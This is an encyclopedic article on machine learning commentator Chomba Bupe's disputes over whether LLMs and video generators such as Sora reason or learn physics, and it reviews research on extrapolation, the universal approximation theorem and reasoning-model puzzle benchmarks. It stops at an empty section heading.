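# Chomba Bupe's online arguments with AI proponents and fellow skeptics

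## Who Chomba Bupe is and what record of his arguments survives

Chomba Bupe is a tech entrepreneur who writes about machine learning on the social network X. He argues there that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, fit and recombine their training data and do not reason. From February 2024 to January 2026, he used this argument to dispute claims by proponents, meaning here people who believe that current models reason or are on a path to general intelligence. One claim was that Sora, OpenAI's video generator, had learned physics. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a fellow skeptic, also rejected that claim in *No, Sora has not “learned physics”*. Bupe and proponents also disagreed about whether a function fitted to data can go beyond that data, and whether LLMs plan ahead or look answers up.

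On his X profile, Bupe calls himself a tech entrepreneur and names machine intelligence as his subject. In a thread of 1 January 2025, he described coming to machine learning from engineering. One longer text of his, *Unsolved Problems in Machine Learning*, is available outside X. It is an undated Quora answer that the website Data Science Central reposted in part. In it, he wrote that he knew of no machine learning problem that anyone considers solved. His examples are image recognition and game playing, so he probably wrote it before LLMs came to dominate the field.

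The rest of the answer is milder than its opening. Bupe teased the laboratory DeepMind for aiming to "solve intelligence" while building programs that play games, then defended the choice because games have simple rules and a program can play years' worth of them in a day. He had also narrowed a project of his own. He set out to build a machine that "sees", found vision far harder than he had expected, and cut the project down to a small niche he could finish. He granted that researchers had solved two standard tests, MNIST (handwritten digits) and ImageNet (labelled photographs). This seems to conflict with his first sentence, unless by a "problem" he meant the human ability rather than the test used to measure it. He gave the example of object detection. Programs of the time drew flat boxes around things in a picture, but real objects have positions and orientations in three dimensions,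 and getting from one to the other is not trivial.

That distinction is reasonable, but someone who discounts every passed test as a small part of the real problem should explain what would count as solving it. Bupe partly did this for vision, citing three-dimensional pose and everyday variation, but it is harder to do for reasoning.

Bupe's general position is that machine learning is function approximation, and that this is not intelligence. Function approximation means adjusting a flexible formula until its outputs match known examples. For example, given a list of house sales and the formula "price = a × area + b", a computer changes a and b until the predicted prices are close to the recorded ones. A neural network is a much larger formula with many more adjustable numbers, called parameters.

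Few proponents would dispute the description, but they do dispute Bupe's inference from "fitted" to "not intelligent." Knowing that developers found a function by fitting does not show what the function does with an input. A network fitted to examples of addition might have stored the sums, or it might carry digits as a schoolchild does. Bupe's inference needs a further premise about what fitted functions cannot do, for instance that they only interpolate between known examples.

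### How an LLM is trained and produces text

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. In pretraining, the first phase of training, developers feed the network an enormous number of passages. At each point in a passage, the network assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly so that the actual next token would have received a higher probability. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave that token, which is about 0.7 for a probability of 50% and about 4.6 for 1%. Nobody labels the data by hand, because the text already contains the correct next token.

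*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to Claude Shannon in 1949. The paper describes earlier systems, called n-gram models, which predicted each word from the preceding words, usually five or fewer. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, was larger, with 175 billion parameters and 570 gigabytes of training text, and models of its type take in a long stretch of preceding text at once.

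To write, the finished network runs in a loop. It receives the text so far and computes a score for each possible next token. The software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token according to them, adds it to the text and starts again. A setting called temperature, T, governs how much chance enters the draw. If s(i) is the score of token i, its probability is

p(i) = exp(s(i)/T) / Σ exp(s(j)/T),

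where the sum runs over all tokens j. Suppose that after "The sky is" only three tokens are in play, with scores of 2 for "blue", 1 for "clear" and 0 for "falling". At T = 1 their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%, and repeated runs will give different sentences. At T = 0.1 "blue" has more than 99.99%. At the limit of zero the software simply takes the top token every time, and chance drops out.

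A language model that has only been pretrained makes a poor assistant. The University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026) illustrates this by giving two versions of a small model, Ministral-3-8B, the same message from someone who feels overwhelmed with work. The base version treats the message as text to continue, because that is all pretraining prepared it to do. The other version, which has had further training, responds as an assistant. Both ran at a temperature of 0.1, so random sampling is unlikely to explain the difference.

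In a thread on 27 March 2024, Bupe described LLM training as having two phases, a common division. *Pretraining*, a guide from the machine learning software company Comet, calls them pretraining, which builds general language ability, and post-training, which refines it. The pattern goes back to InstructGPT, OpenAI's precursor to ChatGPT. Its developers followed pretraining with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example responses, and then with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's responses and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Many developers now add a stage between the two phases, called midtraining, to ease the transition from general text to specialised material.

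The second phase matters to Bupe's case because it changes what the network's probabilities estimate. The network still produces a probability for each next token, but no longer estimates what would come next in a web document. The probabilities now lean towards what earned a good rating, and the rated responses were generated by the model itself. This barely weakens the claim that an LLM is a fitted function, because tuning to ratings is also fitting. But "recombines its training data" is a less exact description of the tuned model than of a base model.

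### The phrase "stochastic parrot"

Skeptics often call LLMs "stochastic parrots", a phrase from the 2021 paper by Bender and colleagues. Most of the paper is about the energy that large models consume, the biases in text scraped from the internet, and the difficulty of documenting such large datasets. Bender and colleagues explain the phrase when they discuss why people take a model's output for meaningful speech. They define a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities of how the forms combine, "without any reference to meaning".

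Bender and colleagues support the definition by arguing that a language pairs forms (sounds, letters, words) with meanings, and that a language model has no access to the meanings because its training data contain only the forms. They argue that high scores on tests of understanding do not count against this, because models exploit accidental cues in the questions, and researchers exposed the lack of understanding by carefully altering the test data to remove those cues. In their view, the impression of sense comes from the reader, because people interpret speech by guessing what the speaker believes and intends, and they keep doing so when there is no speaker. When GPT-3 was prompted in a question-and-answer format about the Russian mercenary company Wagner, it produced a whole career for the company's leader, with dates, units and campaigns, and on this account the reader supplies the coherence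 of that text.

The premise about form comes from an earlier paper, published in 2020 by the linguist Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. In lecture slides on the paper, Bender draws a comparison with infants, who do not learn a language from television or radio alone and need interaction with other people.

Bupe explained the phrase differently in his thread of 22 January 2025, where "stochastic" refers to the random sampling of a token at the end of each turn of the loop. The word's origin makes this reading natural. It descends from a Greek term for guesswork, as the lexicographer Ben Zimmer explained in a January 2024 *Wall Street Journal* column, relayed in Language Log's *Stochastic popinjay and Perso-Arabic art / adab*. The 2021 definition does mention probability, but random sampling matters little to its point. At temperature zero the random draw disappears, so on Bupe's reading the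 parrot is no longer stochastic. For Bender and colleagues nothing important has changed, since the system still handles form without meaning. Conversely, a person who tosses a coin to choose between "begin" and "start" samples at random but is no parrot, because she knows what both words mean.

Bender's reply to a common objection supports the same point. Some leaders in AI have argued that people also repeat what they hear and are therefore stochastic parrots themselves. In *Artificial voices sound like us, but they lack fundamental qualities*, a piece from the Philadelphia public radio station WHYY, Bender answers without appealing to randomness. She says people reuse phrases because the phrases mean something to them and because they intend to communicate.

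The sampling reading is also the weaker one to argue from, and opponents can use it against the phrase "stochastic parrots". *My case against Stochastic Parrots*, a personal web page, likewise takes "stochastic" to refer to the random choice among the top tokens. It argues that the network has already ranked the tokens by then, using learned geometric relationships rather than mere counts of word frequency, and that any intelligence would have to be in the ranking. That seems right, since a chess program that picks at random between two equally good moves plays no worse for it.

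Bupe's argument does not depend on random sampling, because a model run at temperature zero is still a function fitted to data. His argument also differs from Bender's in what evidence would weaken it. Bender's premise is that the training data contain only form, so a model that also learned from cameras and conversation would weaken her argument. It would not weaken Bupe's, because its makers would still have fitted it to data.

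Post-training makes the 2021 premise somewhat harder to defend. Bender and colleagues supported it by pointing out that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Human feedback adds something like a listener's verdict, though it reaches the network only as a number, and a defender can answer that a rating is one more signal about which forms people like. The LessWrong essay *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* concludes that the critique is refuted under some interpretations and valid under others, and attributes the confusion to the lack of a clear definition. A commenter on the essay reads the paper as making only a modest claim about models that have had pretraining and nothing more. If that is correct, skeptics who quote the phrase against a 2025 chatbot, as they commonly do, need an additional argument that the paper did not supply.

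### What the archive preserves

Most of the surviving evidence of Bupe's disputes comes from Thread Reader, a third-party service that copies a thread from X onto a single web page, but only when somebody asks it to. Its profile page for Bupe lists the saved threads by date and shows the opening of each. Other users' replies are missing.

People choose which threads to save, so the collection is not a fair sample of what Bupe wrote. It probably favours posts that somebody found striking, and a topic's absence doesn't show whether he addressed it. The profile page has only the openings of threads, so it tends to preserve his claims without the support for them. A reader who finds a bald statement there cannot fault Bupe for ignoring an objection, since he may have dealt with it later in the thread.

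Because the replies are missing, the archive supports a history of Bupe's positions but gives almost no basis for judging who won any argument. If he denies in an opening that LLMs plan ahead, that is good evidence that he held this view on that date. When he quotes or names the claim he is attacking, the opening is also evidence of what provoked him. It doesn't show whether a proponent answered, how good any answer was, or whether Bupe later gave ground.

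Published research can still test Bupe's claims. An experiment on whether a model chooses a rhyme before it writes the line is relevant to his claims about planning, even if the experimenters didn't know of him. Its result should be treated as a finding about models, not as a reply in a debate.

The openings also contain no view on existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and his view can't be inferred from the rest of his position. Someone can doubt that models understand much and still be alarmed by their effects. Bender and colleagues, for example, deny that language models understand anything, but devote much of their paper to the harm such models can do.

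## 2024: Bupe, Gary Marcus and the claim that Sora learned physics

On 15 February 2024, OpenAI announced Sora, a program that turns a written description into up to a minute of video. OpenAI's accompanying report, *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), described scaling up such models as a "promising path towards building general purpose simulators of the physical world".

Sora is a diffusion model. Its developers compressed videos, cut them into small blocks that each cover part of the picture for a short time, added random noise, and trained a network to predict the clean blocks. To make a new video, the trained network starts from noise and cleans it up, guided by the prompt. The developers did not program in definitions of objects, mass or force. OpenAI reported that scenes still stayed consistent as the camera moved, that a bitten burger kept its bite marks, and that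 people often persisted while hidden from view. The company attributed this to scale alone, because it had given the network no explicit inductive bias for objects or three dimensions. An inductive bias is an assumption that leads a learning method to prefer one fit over others that match the data equally well. OpenAI also admitted that Sora got shattering glass wrong and that objects sometimes appeared from nowhere.

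Jim Fan, a senior researcher at the chipmaker Nvidia, went further and called Sora a "data-driven physics engine", as Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s Sora Is Coming for Your Video Games* reported. A physics engine is the part of a video game that computes how things move. Fan's post, which the newsletter Artificial Insights quoted, credited Sora with learning "intuitive" physics. Users of X objected in a draft correction, preserved in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2024), that Sora uses no real 3D objects. At least one user rated the note helpful on 16 February, but it is unclear whether X ever displayed it under the post. By "data-driven", Fan presumably meant that the network had picked up physics implicitly. The absence of explicit 3D objects doesn't refute that claim, which depends on how the model behaves in situations it has not seen.

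### Bupe's objections and Marcus's

Bupe responded on the day of the announcement. In threads on 15, 16 and 18 February, he argued that Sora remixes its training footage, that a model cannot recover hard rules from video alone, and that predicting planets' positions is not the same as discovering general relativity.

The first claim depends on how small the remixed pieces are. A program that splices whole clips has not learned physics, but one that recombines motions like falling, rolling and bouncing in the right order might pass for a simulator most of the time.

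The second claim is about information, and it has something to it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhysResponse*, give the example of an object sliding to a stop on a level surface. Its acceleration is

a = −μg,

where μ is the coefficient of friction and g is the strength of gravity. The video reveals only the product. A book that slows by 2 metres per second every second could be on a fairly slippery table on Earth (μ about 0.2) or a very rough one on the Moon (μ about 1.2). But if somebody in the same video also drops a pen, its fall gives g, and the slide then gives μ. An ambiguity in one clip need not survive a large collection of clips, so "cannot" is a stronger word than the example supports.

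The third claim separates predicting from explaining. It is the best of the three, and researchers later tested a version of it directly.

In *Sora's Surreal Physics*, Marcus started with OpenAI's sample videos. In one, a chair levitates and changes shape, and a man in a tan shirt walks behind a man in a blue shirt and never reappears. In another, wolf pups appear and disappear. Human infants have some grasp of object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist while hidden, by four or five months of age. OpenAI chose these videos to show, which makes the failures more significant, though a few glitches can't show how often the model gets things right.

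In his second essay, Marcus answered David Friedberg, a host of the *All-In* podcast, who had said that Sora "learned physics, on its own". A physics engine keeps a list of objects and their locations, computes where each will be next, and only then draws the picture. Marcus argued that Sora has no such list. It predicts images, so it produces a smooth-looking continuation even when that violates physics.

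Bupe and Marcus agree that fitting pictures captures how the world looks but not how it works. Bupe attributed Sora's failures to the training footage, while Marcus observed that most of the glitches don't appear in that footage, since nobody filmed a man vanishing behind another. He compared them to the errors left when a computer unpacks a file that was compressed too heavily. The two accounts are compatible if Sora takes small pieces from its training data and joins them badly. Marcus likened the process to morphing and splicing.

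Marcus and Bupe differ more on remedies. Marcus wants systems that represent lasting objects, space, time and causality, and he predicted that more data would not remove the glitches. Bupe's general objection to function approximation gives engineers less guidance on what to build. A network trained on tracked objects instead of pixels would partly satisfy Marcus, but Bupe's objection would still apply because the network would still be a fitted function.

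Bupe and Marcus's agreement about Sora is documented, but there is no known record of either man amplifying the other. Marcus's two essays credit Ed Newton-Rex, Jurgen Gravestein and Axel Coustere for posts or observations but don't name Bupe. No known page shows another skeptic quoting, reposting or crediting Bupe's Sora threads. Doubts that Sora had learned physics were common at the time. Yann LeCun, then head of AI at Meta, called predicting the world by generating pixels "wasteful and doomed to failure", according to The Decoder's *AI video generators like OpenAI's Sora don't grasp basic physics, study finds*.

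### Simulated balls

Sora was a poor subject for experiments because OpenAI had not disclosed its training data, so outsiders couldn't tell which situations were new to it. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), who worked mainly at Tsinghua University and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, avoided this problem in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*. They trained their own video generators, of the same general design as Sora, on a simulated two-dimensional world of coloured shapes.

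They began with three scenes: a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding, and a ball thrown sideways and falling. Training sets ran from 30,000 to 3 million videos, and the main networks from 22 million to 310 million parameters. Each network received three opening frames, enough to work out the balls' velocities, and generated the rest. The error for a video was

e = (1 / (N·T)) Σ |v − v̂|,

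where v is a ball's velocity in the generated video, v̂ is its true velocity in the simulator, and the sum runs over N balls and T frames.

Larger networks and datasets reduced the error for speeds and sizes within the training range. On the constant-speed task, it fell from 0.022 for the smallest network and dataset to 0.012 for the largest, close to the 0.010 that the measuring method gives even on correct videos. The researchers then tested the networks out of distribution, meaning on speeds and sizes outside the training range, and the same large network's error rose to 0.427. More data did not reliably help. A mid-sized network's error was 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 as its training set grew a hundredfold.

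The network did much better with new combinations of familiar objects. In a richer simulated world, Kang and colleagues placed four of eight kinds of object in each scene and reserved ten of the 70 possible combinations for testing. When the network had trained on six combinations, human judges found 67% of its videos of the unseen ones physically abnormal. That fell to 18% with 30 training combinations and 10% with 60. The number of training videos also grew, from 600,000 to 6 million, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. A smaller network trained on all 60 combinations did worse than the larger one, with 24% of its videos judged abnormal.

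The networks' failures closely fit Bupe's word "remix". The project page, also titled *How Far is Video Generation from World Model?*, describes networks trained only on fast balls moving in both directions. Given a slow ball, they sometimes made it turn round after the opening frames, apparently because a reversed training video was the nearest match. A network that had seen only red balls and blue squares turned a blue ball into a blue square. But recombination also produced correct physics. A network trained on videos of either a sliding square or a ball bouncing off a wall, but never both, could show the two events together.

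The researchers also gave some networks the starting state as numbers or as a written description, alongside the frames. Outside the training range, the numbers made the errors slightly worse and the text made them much worse. The frames already held enough information to predict the motion, but the networks had not extracted the rule. Bupe's conclusion therefore holds for these networks, but information missing from the video did not cause their failure in these simple scenes. Missing information was a problem in other scenes, where a ball and a gap differed in width by about a pixel and nobody could tell from the picture whether the ball would fit.

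These were small networks in a simplified world, and a far larger one might behave differently. Still, the rule that a moving ball keeps its speed is about the simplest law in mechanics. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* introduced the Physics-IQ benchmark, which tested real systems, including Sora, Runway and Pika, on fluids, optics, solids, magnetism and heat. It found their physical understanding "severely limited" and unrelated to how realistic their videos looked. However, the systems could already handle some test cases, and the paper allows that a model may learn certain principles from observation alone.

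### Orbits and Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues from Harvard and MIT tested something very close to Bupe's remark about planets, with Newton in place of Einstein. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions very well. Isaac Newton found the force behind the ellipses, and his laws also applied to problems unrelated to planetary paths. The researchers asked whether a network that predicts orbits has learned only the paths, as Kepler did, or also the more general laws behind them, as Newton did.

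They simulated many solar systems with Newton's laws and trained a transformer, the type of network behind LLMs, on the sequences of positions. It predicted orbits accurately, even in systems it had not seen. The researchers then trained it a little further, on a small dataset of the gravitational force at points along the orbits. A network that had organised its knowledge around Newton's law should pick this up easily, because the force depends only on the two masses and the distance between them:

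F = G·m₁·m₂ / r².

The transformer predicted the forces badly. When the researchers searched for the formula that best described its predictions, they got different nonsensical formulas for different portions of the data.

Their general method, the inductive bias probe, applies to any suspected world model, meaning an internal representation of how things behave as opposed to how they look. The experimenter fits the network to many small artificial datasets that obey the rules of the suspected world, then studies how it fills in the rest. In the simplest version, two numbers summarise the result:

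- the probability that the network gives the same answer for two inputs that represent the same state of the world, which should be high;
- one minus the probability that it gives the same answer for inputs that represent different states, which should also be high.

Both are necessary, because a network that always gives the same answer scores perfectly on the first and zero on the second. In the board game Othello, an input is a sequence of moves and the state is the resulting board. Vafa and colleagues found that networks trained on Othello games tended to group positions by which moves were legal next rather than by the board itself. That grouping is enough to predict legal moves, which is what the networks were trained to do.

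A defender could reply that the orbit network might contain the Newtonian quantities without using them. The probe is designed to measure only what a network relies on in a new task, so it would not detect them. That seems the right measure for anyone who hopes to use such a network for science. Bupe made the same point about prediction and discovery in a post on 12 July 2025, the month of the paper. He may have been reacting to the paper, but it is not clear that he was quoting it.

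The most direct answer came in 2026, when *From Kepler to Newton* traced the failure to how Vafa and colleagues' network had handled positions and repaired it with three general assumptions. The first is smoothness. The old network treated positions as separate tokens, so neighbouring points could look unrelated, whereas the new one treats them as numbers. The second is stability, which the researchers taught by having the network correct small errors in its input. With these two assumptions, the network learned Kepler's solution and fitted ellipses. Adding the third, a restriction to the recent past, led it to compute gravitational forces.

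A line of algebra suggests why the last step matters. If x(t) is a planet's position and δ a short interval, then

x(t+δ) ≈ 2x(t) − x(t−δ) + δ²·a(t).

A network given only the last two positions has every term on the right-hand side except the acceleration a(t), which it has to compute from gravity. If it is given a long history, it can instead fit an ellipse and read off the next point.

This result complicates both sides' arguments. The successful network found the law even though it is still a function fitted to positions, so Bupe's distinction describes a common failure of fitting rather than a limit on it. But OpenAI had presented the absence of built-in assumptions as a strength of Sora, and here the network failed without them. None of the three assumptions is about gravity, so they are much weaker than the explicit objects and causes that Marcus asks for, though people still had to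 choose them.

### Newer video models

Proponents can answer that a simulator does not need to learn physical laws. People catch balls without knowing any mechanics, and Kang and colleagues found that more varied training data greatly reduced errors on new combinations. A company with access to much of the world's video might have training data that covers nearly everything a user would ask for. According to The Decoder, Kang wrote on X that an "overfitted world model" was possible for a specific scenario with good enough data.

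Newer models give this reply some support. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) says video models learn physical principles implicitly from huge amounts of footage. Its example is Google's Veo 3, which can show a basketball bouncing downstairs with believable gravity, momentum and squashing on impact. But it is hard to know what produces such a clip. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that an apple may fall in a video because the model has captured the dynamics of the scene or because the prompt described the fall.

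One way to find out is to change the physics and see whether the motion changes too. In November 2026, Li and colleagues tested this on ten models that generate video from a picture and a prompt. The prompts stated gravity, friction or starting speed for everyday events, such as a sliding book that tips a can onto a shelf. The researchers estimated the values in each generated video by rerunning the scene in a simulator with different settings until the motions matched. On videos with correct physics, this method was off by 3.6% for gravity, 1.4% for friction and 1.1% for speed. Even the best models' errors were more than ten times as large.

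The recovered gravity hardly followed the prompts. Its correlation with the requested value was between −0.13 and 0.16 for every model, compared with 0.77 for correct videos. When the prompt specified the Moon's gravity, 1.62 metres per second squared, the model with the lowest gravity error, MiniMax-H3, produced a fall matching 11.8, about a fifth more than Earth's gravity. This would be expected from a model that reproduces the kind of falling most common in its training data.

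A model could ignore a request for lunar gravity and still have learned Earth's, so this test alone is a little unfair to the proponents. Two other results are stronger evidence against their claim. Li and colleagues checked whether objects began to move in the right order, which doesn't require getting any numbers right. Nine models got the order right for between 1% and 28% of pairs, and MiniMax-H3 did so for 54%, although a video in which things barely move also fails. The researchers also tested pairs of conditions on either side of a threshold, where the can falls in one case and stays put in the other. The best model got both right 42% of the time, with prompts that described the expected outcome.

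Further training on 72,000 simulated videos reduced the errors in gravity, friction and speed, even for kinds of event the researchers had held back. The gains also carried over to real footage. Marcus's prediction that more data won't solve the problem therefore looks too sweeping, at least if the data are chosen to show how outcomes depend on physical conditions. Bupe's claim about "video alone" is harder to judge from this, because the prompts gave the physical values in words.

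The evidence favours the two skeptics' view that Sora had not learned physics in the sense Friedberg meant, and the models in the November 2026 tests still did not reliably follow physical laws. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, likewise concludes that current video models capture patterns that accompany physical behaviour but do not enforce physical laws. Bupe's stronger claim, that a model can never learn the rules from video alone, remains unproven. The survey leaves open whether a system can learn to model the world by watching, or whether it must also act and see what its actions change.

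## April 2024 to January 2026: whether a fitted function can go beyond its data

Kang and colleagues' video networks predicted a ball's motion well at speeds within their training range but badly at speeds outside it. Bupe regards this as normal for a fitted function, and he argued for that view mathematically in several threads on X between April 2024 and January 2026. He starts from the universal approximation theorem, which AI proponents sometimes cite as proof that a large enough network can learn anything.

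### What the theorem guarantees

Adam Mickiewicz University's *The Universal Approximation Theorem* gives a version from 1989. Take any continuous function f whose inputs all lie between 0 and 1, and choose a tolerance ε, however small. Then there is a network with one layer of hidden units such that

|f(x) − Σ αⱼ·σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ)| < ε

for every x in that region. Each term of the sum is one unit with its own adjustable numbers αⱼ, wⱼ and bⱼ, and σ is a fixed curve, for instance an S-shape. On 24 April 2024, Bupe pointed out that the guarantee holds only within a region. He is right. Outside it, the network can produce any values at all without violating the inequality.

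His proof by lookup table divides the region into small bins and stores one value of the function in each. For f(x) = x² between 0 and 4, suppose there are 400 bins of width 0.01, each storing the value at its midpoint. No x in this range is more than 0.005 from a midpoint, and the curve's slope never exceeds 8, so the error is at most 0.005 × 8 = 0.04. At x = 10, however, the nearest bin is the last one, which stores 3.995², or about 16, while the true value is 100. Using 4,000 bins cuts the maximum error inside the region to 0.004 but leaves the answer at x = 10 almost unchanged.

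On 14 November 2024, Bupe described neural networks as dividing space with hyperplanes, which are flat boundaries such as a point on a line or a line in a plane. This fits networks whose units output the larger of zero and wⱼ·x + bⱼ. Such a network is made of straight pieces, and beyond its last boundary it continues in a straight line instead of repeating the last stored value as the table does. If its last piece matches the height and slope of x² at x = 4, it gives 16 + 8 × 6 = 64 at x = 10. That is closer to the true value of 100 than the table's answer, but the error is (x − 4)², which keeps growing. The description fits LLMs less well, because they multiply together quantities that each depend on the input, which bends the pieces.

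On 20 December 2024, Bupe added that being able to compute anything is not the same as being able to learn it. For example, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm prove in *A Universal Uniform Approximation Theorem for Neural Networks* that one fixed network, which feeds its output back into itself, can approximate every computable function without learning any of them, provided that someone supplies an encoding of the function with the input. According to lecture notes from the University of British Columbia, finding the best weights is NP-hard in general, even for a single unit, so no known method is fast in every case. But this is a worst-case result, and developers routinely train very large networks successfully.

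### Which assumptions a learner makes

On 12 January 2026, Bupe argued that infinitely many functions fit the same data. Suppose a learner sees three points on the curve x²: (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 4). Every function of the form

x² + k·x(x − 1)(x − 2)

passes through all three, whatever the value of k. At x = 10 it equals 100 + 720k, so the data allow any answer.

If the learner can fit only quadratics, ax² + bx + c, the three points require c = 0, a + b = 1 and 4a + 2b = 4, so a = 1 and b = 0. The learner then predicts exactly 100 at x = 10 from three examples, whereas the table failed there with 400 stored values. The quadratic is also a fitted function, so fitting alone does not prevent extrapolation, the estimation of values outside the range of the known examples.

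The success depends on the restriction and is fragile. If somebody had measured the third point as 4.1 instead of 4, the same learner would predict 104.5. If the true curve were a cubic, its prediction could be wrong by any amount. Bupe's premise that a learner needs assumptions to go beyond its data therefore stands. His critics can contest his next step, the claim that machine learning assumes only smoothness, roughly that similar inputs have similar outputs. From smoothness alone, a learner can indeed infer little about distant points.

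Developers usually build in other inductive biases besides smoothness. An image network that applies the same small filter across the whole picture can often recognise a shape in a corner where no training picture had one. The orbit network in *From Kepler to Newton* also relied on a restriction to the recent past.

For LLMs, the important assumption is that the same network runs again at every token. A child's method of addition shows why. Adding one column of digits takes only a table of 200 entries, one for each combination of top digit, bottom digit and a carry of 0 or 1. Each entry gives a digit to write and a new carry. Someone who applies this table from right to left can add numbers of any length, including numbers far longer than any in the examples. The table covers only a bounded region, as Bupe says it must, but each step stays inside that region even when the whole problem does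 not. An LLM that writes out its working could do the same. The universal approximation theorem doesn't settle whether training produces a model that has such a table and applies it reliably.

### Inside and outside in high dimensions

Interpolation means estimating values between known examples. It is easy to distinguish from extrapolation when a function has a single input, but much harder when the input is a photograph. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, count a new point as interpolation if it falls inside the convex hull of the training data, the smallest shape without dents that contains every training point. They argue, from theory and experiment, that this almost never happens in more than about 100 dimensions.

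A rough calculation shows why. A point inside the hull must at least lie between the smallest and largest training values of every input. With N training points and d independent inputs, the probability of that is

((N − 1)/(N + 1))ᵈ.

For 1,000 training points and 3,000 inputs, about as many as in a 32-by-32-pixel colour picture, this comes to 0.25%. The hull is also much smaller than the box these ranges define.

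Taken literally, the result refutes the claim that neural networks only interpolate, since image classifiers do work on new photographs. But it supports the proponents' case less than it seems to, because a new picture of a cat can lie outside the hull and still closely resemble thousands of training pictures. *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (2022) also points out that images often vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, so the number of pixels overstates the dimension that matters. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that their results cast doubt on the usual definition of interpolation as a guide to how well a network generalises.

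Skeptics can restate their claim without referring to the convex hull. François Chollet's textbook *Deep Learning with Python* calls deep learning models big curves fitted to data and says they struggle to adapt to novelty. This claim concerns inputs that differ in kind from the training data, and experiments can test it.

### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models, LLMs that write out long working before they answer. The researchers wanted problems that they could make harder without changing the rules, and that were less likely than standard mathematics tests to appear in training data with their answers.

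Their best-known puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi. A player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg to hold disks temporarily and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. To free the largest disk, the player must first move the n − 1 disks above it, then move them back on top afterwards. The shortest solution therefore takes T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1 moves, or 2ⁿ − 1. In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue pieces swap sides along a line, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, the player must ferry pairs of people safely in a small boat, and in Blocks World, the player rearranges stacked blocks.

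The researchers mainly tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, and compared the first two with versions that answer without long working. They collected 25 answers for each puzzle size, and a simulator replayed every move. With five disks, which take 31 moves, Claude was nearly perfect. The reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves. It collapsed at 24 moves in Checker Jumping, with four pieces of each colour, and at 11 moves in River Crossing, with three pairs. Near the point of collapse, the models wrote less working, although they had plenty of room to write more.

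Shojaee and colleagues suggest that models did poorly on River Crossing because the web contains few large examples of it. That would fit Bupe's view that models depend on what they have seen, but the researchers had no access to the training data.

They also put a solution procedure in the prompt, and the models still collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes. The result is striking for Hanoi, because the procedure produces the moves directly. It is weaker for Checker Jumping, where the procedure was to try every legal move and backtrack from dead ends, so a model that followed it would still have had to search.

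In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Marcus called the paper "pretty devastating to LLMs". He connected it to an argument he has made since 1998, that neural networks generalise within the distribution of their training data and tend to break down outside it. He conceded that many people also make mistakes with eight disks, but answered that people invented computers to do such tedious work reliably, and that a general intelligence should combine human flexibility with that reliability. This is a sensible demand to make of a product, but the concession somewhat weakens his case. If people who lose their place in a 255-move sequence can still reason, the same failure doesn't show that a model can't reason.

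### Replies and retests

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment he credits mostly to Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) objected to the experiment itself. At about ten tokens a move, a 64,000-token limit allows a full Tower of Hanoi solution for only 12 or 13 disks, and a model in another user's test had stopped listing moves on purpose. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, yet Apple's researchers had counted these cases as failures. Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks. They did very well, though he ran only a few trials.

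The objection about River Crossing was correct, and a revised version of Apple's paper drops the impossible cases and Hanoi above 12 disks. Neither change removes the main result. The models had already failed River Crossing at three pairs, and in Hanoi with eight disks their first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50, long before they ran out of tokens. The program test is harder to interpret because code for the Tower of Hanoi is all over the web, so a model could write it from memory.

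In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested whether long outputs explained the failures by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Hanoi moves at a time. The model still struggled at around eight disks, so long answers were not the whole problem. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, it did far better than Apple's results would suggest, and it reliably ferried 100 pairs across in a boat for four. Its hardest cases were four and five pairs in a boat for three, where few sequences of crossings are safe. Difficulty depended on how few safe sequences there were, and hardly at all on the number of people.

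In April 2026, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues published a larger retest, *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*. They gave nine kinds of puzzle to six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5 Pro solved about 80% of the instances, but average success fell sharply as the puzzles grew. On the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi, every model except Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 failed completely. Some failures may have been due to formatting alone, since the checking program rejected any answer in the wrong format. Developers have since released stronger models.

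Utsho and colleagues treat a sudden collapse as a sign of pattern matching, on the assumption that a system following an algorithm would get worse gradually. Their own formula gives a reason to doubt this. If a model gets each move right with probability p, it completes the whole Hanoi puzzle with probability

p^(2ⁿ − 1).

For p = 0.999, the chance of making every move correctly is 77% with eight disks, 36% with ten and under 2% with twelve. A system that follows the right procedure with a small, constant error rate would therefore also seem to collapse. But a constant error rate doesn't explain everything, because in Apple's tests Claude sometimes made its first mistake earlier with twelve disks than with ten.

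### Attention over long contexts

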